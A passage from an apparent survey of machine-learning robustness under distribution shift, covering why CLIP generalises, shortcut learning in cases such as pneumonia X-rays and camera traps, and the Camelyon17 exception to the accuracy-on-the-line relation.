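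In a case like this, the loss of effective robustness is less serious than it sounds. The adapted model is far more accurate than before on ImageNet and almost as accurate on the other test sets. Its effective robustness fell mainly because the line predicts much higher accuracy on new data for a model with 85.4% ID accuracy than for one with 76.2%. For a user, the adaptation means nine points more accuracy on ImageNet-like photographs and a few points less on renditions.

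### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive training method, which compares matching and mismatched pairs.

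The earlier experiments with random subsets of training data had ruled out the number of images as the source of CLIP's robustness. To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet images back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained CLIP models on the images with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line. Starting from OpenAI's text network, which had learned from the full 400 million pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

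They also tried the reverse, taking a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust and removing nearly all the language. The dataset was YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned images from Flickr. A network first learned from the images alone. Fang and colleagues then trained it to classify, using the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The result came close to CLIP trained on all the images and captions:

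| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images only, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two remaining candidates, prompts and contrastive training, also failed to explain the robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some wordings increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random answers had the same effect. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. The only explanation left was the distribution of the training images. On this account, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied web images that nobody has labelled by hand.

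The controlled comparisons involve weak models. The best CLIP model trained on the recovered Flickr text reached about 32% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary captions, so the conclusion about OpenAI's much stronger models depends on the lines staying straight at higher accuracies. Some evidence suggests they do. The developers of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, report that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models.

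### Mixing sources of data

If varied data make models robust, combining several datasets should help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), using image-text pairs from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million pairs from each.

No training source was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. Effective robustness therefore depends on both the training source and the shift, and a high value on one shift is weak evidence of a high value on another.

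Nguyen and colleagues then combined YFCC with LAION, a large collection of images and text from across the web. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from each fell on a line between the lines for models trained on either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs did not change this. On each shift, the models trained on both sources were less robust than models trained only on whichever source was better for that shift.

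A simple theory reproduces the effect. As in the Gaussian model of accuracy on the line, there are two classes on opposite sides of a centre, but now each dataset has its own direction θ, along which its two classes differ. For a model trained on data with direction θ and tested on an ID set and an OOD set, the slope of the line on the probit scale is

slope = (cos(θ_OOD, θ) × ρ_OOD) / (cos(θ_ID, θ) × ρ_ID)

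Here cos(θ_OOD, θ) is the cosine of the angle between the directions of the OOD data and the training data, so it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. ρ measures the difference between the classes relative to the noise in each test set. The amount of training data and the randomness of the training method affect both accuracies equally, so they cancel out. This explains why changing either one moves a model along the line, while a new training source gives a new line.

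Suppose the ID and OOD directions are 60 degrees apart and both test sets are equally noisy. One training source points in the ID direction, which gives a slope of cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5. A second source points halfway between the two directions, 30 degrees from each, which gives a slope of 1. If both sources have equally strong signals, an equal mixture points 15 degrees from the ID direction and 45 degrees from the OOD direction, so its slope is cos 45° / cos 15°, or about 0.73. At 90% ID accuracy, models trained on the first source, the second source and the mixture would reach OOD accuracies of 74%, 90% and 83%, respectively.

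Developers can use the same pattern to predict the effect of a mixture without training on it. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of two CLIP models, each trained on one source, and the combined predictions followed the line of a single model trained on both. A developer with one model per source can therefore estimate the line for the combined dataset, but still needs labelled test data from the shift in question.

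These results suggest that diversity is a poor explanation of CLIP's robustness. If diversity itself were the cause, training on the mixture should have produced more robustness than training on its individual sources. It seems more likely that a source helps on a given shift when it contains images like those in the new test set.

### Web data without renditions

ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so sketches and paintings are new to a model trained on it. A model trained on web images, such as CLIP, has probably seen many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of CLIP's success on renditions depends on such images.

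An earlier study had removed images that closely resembled those in the test sets from the training data, and CLIP still did well. But removing a near-copy of a test sketch leaves millions of other sketches, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the image preserved fine texture. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, which then sorted a version of LAION with about 200 million images. They set the classifiers so strictly that about 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there, which meant discarding many doubtful ones. At least 7.9% of LAION were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images.

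They built a set of 57 million natural images from the sorted images and trained CLIP on it from scratch. For comparison, they trained other models on two equally large sets, one drawn at random from LAION and one in which renditions replaced 13 million of the natural images.

| Training set of 57 million images | Average accuracy on natural images | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
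| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on natural images barely changed. Putting only clear renditions back restored nearly all of the accuracy (second row), which suggests that the loss did not come mainly from the ambiguous images, such as collages, that the strict sorting had also removed. Several test sets also contained images of the wrong style, and the difference grew to 17.8% against 39.6% after Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them. The ratio between the two accuracies stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

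However, only part of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, the model trained only on natural images was as far above the ImageNet line as models trained on unfiltered web data, so drawings cannot explain that advantage. Web photographs may include more of the odd angles and backgrounds found in ObjectNet, but the experiment did not filter for those, and the cause is still unknown.

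### Coverage or robustness

This leads to an objection to much of the work on CLIP. If the training data contain sketches, sketches are not OOD for the model, and a good score on them reflects this coverage rather than an ability to handle something new. Mayilvahanan and colleagues draw this conclusion for renditions and describe the apparent generalisation of web-trained models as an illusion.

One can reply that coverage is what most users need. A company that wants to sort scanned drawings has no reason to care whether its model generalised from photographs or learned from other drawings, as long as it works. Any developer can also collect broader data, whereas most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested helped little on natural shifts.

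The reply is right about conditions that the training data cover, but the user has to know which conditions those are. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, one of the easiest standard tests in the field, and a simple classifier working directly on the pixels does better. OpenAI searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. Nobody could have predicted this failure from CLIP's excellent results on sketches.

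Coverage is also a matter of degree. Mayilvahanan and colleagues added increasing numbers of renditions, such as drawings, to training sets with different numbers of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A network therefore learns something useful about renditions from natural images, though far less per image than it learns from renditions themselves.

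### The choice of reference set

The ImageNet test set is in-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but it is only a reference set for CLIP, which learned from other images. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference set can determine which model looks robust.

"Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data" compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the new data. Among models with the same ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly had higher ImageNet-V2 accuracy. The paper then compared models with the same accuracy on a test set made from YFCC images, and the ImageNet models mostly had higher ImageNet-V2 accuracy.

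For example, suppose models A and B both score 76% on the new data. Model A scores 90% on test images from its own training source and 84% on images from B's source, while model B scores 84% on images from A's source and 90% on images from its own. If A's source is the reference, the line from the first example predicts 76% for model A but only 67% for model B, so model B appears to have 9 points of effective robustness. If B's source is the reference, the same line makes model A appear to have the 9 points. Each model looks robust when the reference set does not match its training data.

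Shi and colleagues propose to use both reference sets at once. In place of a line they fit a plane:

logit(OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(first ID accuracy) + w₂ × logit(second ID accuracy) + b

The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the ends of the scale much like the probit. Effective robustness is then how far a model's accuracy lies above the plane's prediction. For 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture, using both ImageNet and LAION as references instead of ImageNet alone raised the share of variation explained from 0.22 to 0.98 on renditions and from 0.28 to 0.94 on sketches. An extra constant always improves a fit somewhat, but is unlikely to account for gains this large.

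The apparent robustness of the LAION models almost disappeared. The table gives averages over four shifted test sets, in percentage points. Shi and colleagues fitted the baselines to ImageNet, LAION and mixed models together, so the ImageNet models start below zero.

| Models | Effective robustness, ImageNet as reference | Effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −5.1 | 0.0 |
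| CLIP, trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, trained on LAION, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −1.3 | 2.0 |
| The same, with parameters averaged before and after fine-tuning | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.6 | 1.3 |

Shi and colleagues did not use the last three groups to fit the baselines, so these rows test the method on new models. For the OpenCLIP models, the typical prediction error fell from 22.6 points with the line to 2.6 with the plane, although they still scored 7.5 points above the plane's prediction on renditions. For the fine-tuned models, the plane was hardly better than the line, with an average error of 3.3 points instead of 3.6.

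The first column also shows that fine-tuning shrank the LAION models' advantage. They were 11 points further above the line than the ImageNet models before fine-tuning and about 4 points further afterwards. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as fine-tuning went on. A method called WiSE-FT, which averages each parameter's values from before and after fine-tuning, kept the advantage. Shi and colleagues do not draw a firm conclusion about these averaged models because the models' training distribution is unclear.

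Fang and colleagues conclude that the training data made CLIP robust, while Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP has no effective robustness. These claims conflict less than they seem to, since both attribute CLIP's OOD accuracy to its data. Adding a second reference set changes the accuracy one should expect from the LAION models on sketches, but not the accuracy they achieve. Since LAION contains many renditions, a test set drawn from it probably contains some too. Good accuracy on that set would then already reflect the coverage of renditions that Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed.

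The plane is an improvement for prediction because one formula covers models with different training data. But it needs a test set from every training distribution, and the developers of many large models, including CLIP, have not released their training data. Fitting a plane for more than two sources would also require training many more models. Shi and colleagues themselves doubt whether the usual "OOD" test sets are still OOD for models trained on web data.

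Research on newer vision-language models has mostly turned to broader benchmarks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests recent models on corrupted images and reports that robustness does not depend simply on the number of parameters. This agrees with the earlier finding that size alone does not move a model above the line, though the corruptions are synthetic and the results may not hold for natural shifts. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares CLIP with the newer SigLIP2 and BLIP2 on natural adversarial images, and argues that robustness evaluations have neglected both such images and tasks other than classification.

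### Better and worse mistakes

*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) proposes another measure, which doesn't require knowing the training data. It is based on which mistakes a model makes on ImageNet instead of how many. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts as less serious than mistaking it for a car.

They measure this with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the most specific category that contains both. If y is the right class and y′ the model's answer, the distance is

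D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(LCA of y and y′)

where f measures how specific a category is. Shi, Gare and colleagues use information content for f, but depth in the tree is easier to follow. In a simple tree that runs from "thing" through "animal", "mammal" and "carnivore" to "cat", the cat is at depth 4. Cat and dog meet at "carnivore", at depth 3, so the distance is 1. Cat and car meet only at "thing", at depth 0, so the distance is 4. A model's score is the average distance over all the images it gets wrong.

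A model's mistakes can show which features it relies on. A network that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will sometimes confuse them with cranes or flamingos. One that relies on the grass around them may answer "lion", and it will fail when the ostrich appears in a drawing without grass. In a simulation with artificial data, a model that used the misleading features had better ID accuracy but a larger LCA distance and worse OOD accuracy than a model that used the stable ones.

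Shi, Gare and colleagues then examined 75 models, 36 trained on ImageNet's class labels and 39 trained with language. No single line relates ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted data for both families, because the vision-language models are often better on shifted data at the same or lower ImageNet accuracy. A single line did fit both families when LCA distance on ImageNet replaced ImageNet accuracy, with a strong linear correlation between smaller distances and higher accuracy on severely shifted test sets. They also report that training or prompting models to respect the class hierarchy improved accuracy on new data, which suggests that the relation is more than a coincidental difference between the two families.

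Computing LCA distance requires only ImageNet labels and a class hierarchy. If no hierarchy exists, automatically grouping similar classes can produce one. A developer could use LCA distance to choose between models with very different training data before seeing any data from the new setting. Predicting a model's accuracy from the distance is harder, because the slope and intercept must come from models already tested in that setting.

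## Shortcut learning as a mechanism of failure

A network that recognises ostriches by the grass around them relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions the model is meant for. Shortcuts explain why models lose accuracy under a given shift, whereas the accuracy lines describe only how much they lose. If researchers can identify a model's shortcuts before it fails, they could know which shifts to test, even without an accuracy line to predict the size of the loss.

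### Shortcuts and other errors

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules that a network might learn by the data on which they work:

| Rule | Training data | New data from the same source | Data from a different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative rule | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitted rule | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
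| Intended rule | works | works | works |

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but it does no better than random guessing when the positions change, because it learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape. Either feature was enough to classify every training picture, so nothing in the training data indicated that the researchers intended the network to use shape.

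An ID test exposes overfitting but not a shortcut, because the shortcut works on ID data too. Wrong labels and hard inputs, such as badly blurred photographs, cause errors even in a network that uses the intended features. To identify a shortcut, a researcher can change only the suspected feature, for example by moving a star into a corner where only moons appeared during training. If the network now classifies the star as a moon, it was relying on position. Geirhos and colleagues recount a similar test on rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze. The rats lost this ability once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

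### Animals and their backgrounds

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so a network can learn the scene along with the animals. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations.

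The network misclassified 19.1% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so label shift probably does not explain the difference.

To reduce the influence of the background, Beery and colleagues cut out the animals and trained a network on these crops. Its error rate was 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping shrank the gap from 22 points to 11, but this overstates the background's role because cropping also makes the task easier everywhere. On the probit scale, the gap only shrinks from 0.65 to 0.54. Much of the loss must therefore come from something cropping doesn't remove, such as lighting, camera angle or the strip of background still visible around the animal. More pictures from the same places barely helped, since the network classified 80.6% of the cropped animals at new locations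 correctly with a quarter of the training images and 83.4% with all of them.

Later papers cite the photographs at the start of this study more often than its camera-trap experiment. A commercial program recognised a cow in a pasture but did not list "cow" among its top five labels for cows on a beach. The photographs illustrate the idea well, but the experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that the background explains only part of the failure.

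### X-rays and their hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a clearer case of shortcut learning. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the others.

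The measure of performance here is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the model's high score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined data but only 20% of the others. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single hospital, and the model's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

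A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The pneumonia model could therefore have used this information. To test whether such models do, Zech and colleagues trained five of them on datasets of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

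| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the model scored on the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, all four unbalanced models scored lower than the balanced one. The gain at the training hospitals is clear, but the size of the loss in Indiana is uncertain because the data there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

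A shortcut can also inflate the ID score without making the model worse elsewhere. The original combined model scored 0.815 in Indiana, while models trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756. A hospital in Indiana would have had no reason to prefer either single-source model, but it would have been wrong to expect the combined model to match its ID score of 0.931.

### When the shortcut is more accurate

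Suppose a model can diagnose patients from either of two features. A shadow on the lung gives the right answer for 85% of patients at every hospital. A mark left by the scanner gives the right answer for 95% of patients in the training data, because the hospital that supplied the data uses one of its scanners mainly for very sick people. Training that rewards accuracy will favour the mark.

If the mark is still right for 92% of patients at a new hospital, the model that uses it has lost three points of accuracy but still beats the other model by seven. If the mark is right for only 60%, the shortcut model is 25 points worse. The two models are equally accurate when the mark is right for 85%. A company that sells to many hospitals may even prefer the shortcut model, because its average accuracy is higher if the mark is right for 92% of patients at more than about 78% of the hospitals and for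 60% at the rest. Patients at those remaining hospitals would get a model that is wrong 40% of the time.

Letting the model use both features may not help. Suppose sick and healthy patients are equally common, and each feature is wrong equally often in both groups, independently of the other. When the features disagree in the training data, the mark is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule for that data always follows the mark and ignores the shadow.

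*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls it a structural failure when the best model for the training data has to use a shortcut. It cites a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious spots. The ink may have reflected things that the doctors knew but the photographs didn't show. The ink would be missing in a clinic that used the network to decide which spots were suspicious.

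### When the sound feature would be enough

Structural failure doesn't explain why a network would use the background to tell cows from camels, since the animal's shape is enough to tell them apart. A common explanation is that training favours simple features. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual training algorithms are biased towards simple functions, and that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. What counts as simple depends on the network. The network that learned the positions of stars and moons had a connection from every pixel to every unit in its first layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it could not have learned that shortcut.

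Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that simplicity can't fully explain shortcut learning. They constructed tasks in which a simple linear rule could use a feature that was always right, while the shortcut was sometimes wrong. Linear classifiers still relied on the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

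Geometric skew affects the maximum-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose every animal has a shape score, positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background score of +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows are on grass, and a few of these look odd, with shape scores as low as 0.2. The few cows on sand all have shape scores of at least 1. The camels follow the same pattern with the signs reversed, so most of them are on sand.

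- With shape alone, the classifier needs a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.
- With weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background, an odd cow on grass scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1, and a typical cow on sand scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1.

The second solution has much smaller weights, so the classifier learns it. An odd cow on sand then scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the classifier labels it a camel. The classifier that used only shape would have labeled it correctly.

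Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the minority (here the cows on sand and the camels on grass) by the sound feature, divided by the size needed to classify all the examples that way. The weight w on the shortcut then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example r is 1/5, so the shortcut's weight w must be between about 0.1 and 4. If r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. If r is 1, w can't be above zero, so the classifier doesn't use the shortcut. In experiments with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, classifiers needed larger weights for larger datasets. A small minority therefore tends to have a small r, which makes the classifier more likely to rely on the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger datasets contain more unusual examples, but they don't prove it.

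Statistical skew comes from the training process and can occur without any unusual cows. At the start of training, every example usually has about the same influence. If the background matches the label in a share p of the examples, the first step changes the weight on the background in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 95% and zero when p is 50%. Later steps reduce the background's influence relative to shape, but this relative influence falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it therefore requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 units to 1,000,000.

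To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which an added feature, such as a coloured line, agreed with the label as often as it disagreed. They then duplicated the examples in which it agreed until they outnumbered the others by 10 to 1. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but neural networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the added feature than those trained on the original data, and lost more accuracy when it changed.

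The proofs cover only linear classifiers on these easy tasks. The shortcut has no influence on such classifiers if both skews are absent. Two separate causes appear even in this simple setting, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains reliance on shortcuts. Fixing one cause may leave the other in place.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues found that two copies of a model trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so shortcuts don't come only from the training data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on ID data. Some of these models may use the intended features and others a shortcut, and we can't tell which from an ID test.

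"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports experiments in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The experiments repeated the training while changing only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and other random steps. The resulting models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy but differed on stress tests, which examine one kind of input at a time, such as images from a different camera or patients from one group.

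This is a problem for the requirement that a failure law carry over to new units. A company that retrains its model for an update produces a new unit, and the old unit's behaviour under shift may not reliably predict the new one's. The problem also affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that in 86% of medical-imaging classification papers, the claim to outperform earlier models has more than a 5% chance of being false. Such claims need more evidence when variation between random seeds is included.

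Underspecification can coexist with accuracy on the line, where models with equal ID accuracy also have nearly equal OOD accuracy. In the Gaussian model of the line, models stay close to it because the data shift in a random direction, along which the models' weights are small. A stress test for a shortcut instead shifts the data in a direction along which some models have large weights. Shortcuts may also explain why more accurate models do worse on some groups of images, a pattern that average accuracy hides.

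### Large pretrained models

Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that enlarging a dataset rarely removes shortcuts. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this for models trained on far more data than the X-ray networks.

The hospital problem also appears in pathology, where developers train large general-purpose models on tissue images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found that all of them strongly represented the medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict from their output than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of other classes from the same centre. The paper also introduces a robustness index, which measures how far biology outweighs the medical centre in determining which images a model represents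 as similar. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a similar index and images from 34 centres to evaluate attempts to make ten models more robust.

Sound recordings allow more control, because a researcher can mix any foreground with any background. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) combined sounds such as coughing with quieter, unrelated background sounds such as church bells. A model sees one or five labelled examples of each class and must then classify new recordings. Many methods did much worse when the backgrounds no longer matched the classes, even with large pretrained audio models. Methods with similar scores on the standard test also differed widely in how far their scores fell, as D'Amour and colleagues would expect.

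In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 shortcuts that mislead models that answer questions about images. In one, a model mistakes a sunny scene for a rainy one because someone is holding an umbrella. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept those where GPT-4o and then human reviewers attributed the error to a misleading feature. For each of these questions, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

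OpenAI's o3, which was not among those three, correctly answered 50.0% of the questions about pictures with the misleading feature and 85.5% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.4% and 78.8%. Random guessing would give 40.7%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results suggest that models from different companies share many shortcuts.

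These results don't show how often shortcuts cause errors in use, because Yang and colleagues selected cases where a feature misleads. Only about 1% of GPT-4o's original errors passed every check. The real share of errors caused by shortcuts could be much higher, since the first check depended on GPT-4o's diagnosis of its mistakes.

Training can reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on some of the shortcuts, and its accuracy on shortcuts it had not seen rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. This drop fits the case in which the scanner mark still works at the new hospital, because features that sometimes mislead are often useful.

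Some medical benchmarks contain shortcuts that let models answer questions about images without seeing them. *NeuroQA* (2026) cites a finding that leading models keep 70 to 99% of their accuracy on questions about medical images when the images are removed. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Without the images, models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, except for GPT-4o, which often refused to answer and scored 3.4%. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan, although *MedQA-MM* (2026) cautions that models may still use the images when they have them.

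### Is this a mechanism in the engineer's sense?

Shortcut learning has several properties of a mechanism, including that it gives a cause for the failure and that researchers can induce it. Zech and colleagues induced it by moving pneumonia cases between hospitals, and Abu Ayoub and colleagues by changing the background noise.

Knowing which shortcut a model uses also lets us predict the direction of its errors. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the chest tube used to treat it. Zech and colleagues expect that a model that relies on the tube would miss the condition in patients who arrive at an emergency department without one. The pathology errors can be predicted in more detail, because knowing the centre helps predict which wrong class the model will assign.

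Researchers usually identify the shortcut only after the failure. Zech and colleagues discovered by looking through images that two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different makers, one of which stored its images with inverted colours. By then a network had learned to tell the departments apart without error. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) observes that researchers typically investigate such correlations only when a test has exposed a problem. The robustness index for pathology is a partial exception, because developers can compute it before deployment, but only because they already suspect that the medical centre is acting as a shortcut.

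Explaining failures by shortcuts can also be circular. If a shortcut is by definition a rule that fails on OOD data, then "the model failed because it used a shortcut" explains nothing. The explanation is informative only when a separate experiment shows that the model depends on the suspected feature, as with the generated umbrella pictures.

Researchers also disagree about what "spurious" means. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but Bell and Wang found that few machine-learning papers use this definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, doesn't generalise, is one a human would not use, or is harmful. These criteria can conflict. If hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, a model that identifies the condition by detecting tubes may generalise very well to other hospitals and still be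 useless for finding untreated patients. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same model has a shortcut.

For an engineer, the most serious gap is that the theory of shortcut learning gives no failure rate, whereas the Arrhenius model can be used to calculate how long a part will last. Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem bounds the weight that a simple classifier puts on a shortcut, but the error rate also depends on how often the shortcut misleads at the new site. In the scanner example, the shortcut misleads 8% of the time at one hospital and 40% at the other, and an engineer could not learn either number by studying the classifier.

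Knowing which shortcut a model uses can make its loss of accuracy on new data easier to estimate. If a pneumonia model relies on which scanner took the image, for example, a hospital can check its records for how often patients from each scanner had pneumonia, without running the model or labelling new images. If the link between scanner and pneumonia is much weaker than in the training data, the hospital has a warning before deployment that the model may be less accurate there. The estimate will be rough, because real networks combine many features, and it covers only shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

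## When the linear relation weakens or reverses

A developer who trusts accuracy on the line will pick the model with the best ID score. This is unreliable when models with the same ID score differ widely on new data. It is worse when models with higher ID scores tend to do worse on new data, because the developer is then likely to pick one of the worst models. Researchers have found both problems, but it is unclear how common the reversal is.

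### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The paper that established accuracy on the line also reports one of its clearest exceptions, on Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. A model has to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so slides from a new hospital look different from those the model was trained on.

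Miller and colleagues trained a range of networks and simpler models on this task. Those with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Because the task has two possible answers, 50% is no better than guessing. ID accuracy alone is therefore almost useless for predicting how well a model will do at the new hospital.

The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs does not explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

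The test set may cause some of the spread in OOD accuracy on Camelyon17. Patches from one slide look alike, so a network that misclassifies one will probably misclassify many others, and thousands of patches amount to far fewer independent tests. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a dataset with altered copies of a few original images. OOD accuracy varied much more when the copies were in the test set than when they were in the training set. Testing on slides from more patients could therefore reduce the spread.

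Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later trained 944 other models and found a much tighter relation in Camelyon17, with correlations of 0.99 for one new hospital and 0.80 for another. The rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, were lower, at 0.81 and 0.48. A few models that do badly everywhere can produce a high ordinary correlation even if the good models are in no particular order, and the order of the good models is what matters most to a buyer comparing several with 95% ID accuracy. Whether Camelyon17 has an accuracy line thus seems to depend on which models a researcher includes.

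### How model selection can hide a reversal

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and found an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy. They started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed.

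The differences in ID accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues used a second method to produce a wider range of models. They trained 24 copies of the last layer together and added a penalty when two copies responded to the same features:

total loss = classification loss + 10 × similarity between the copies

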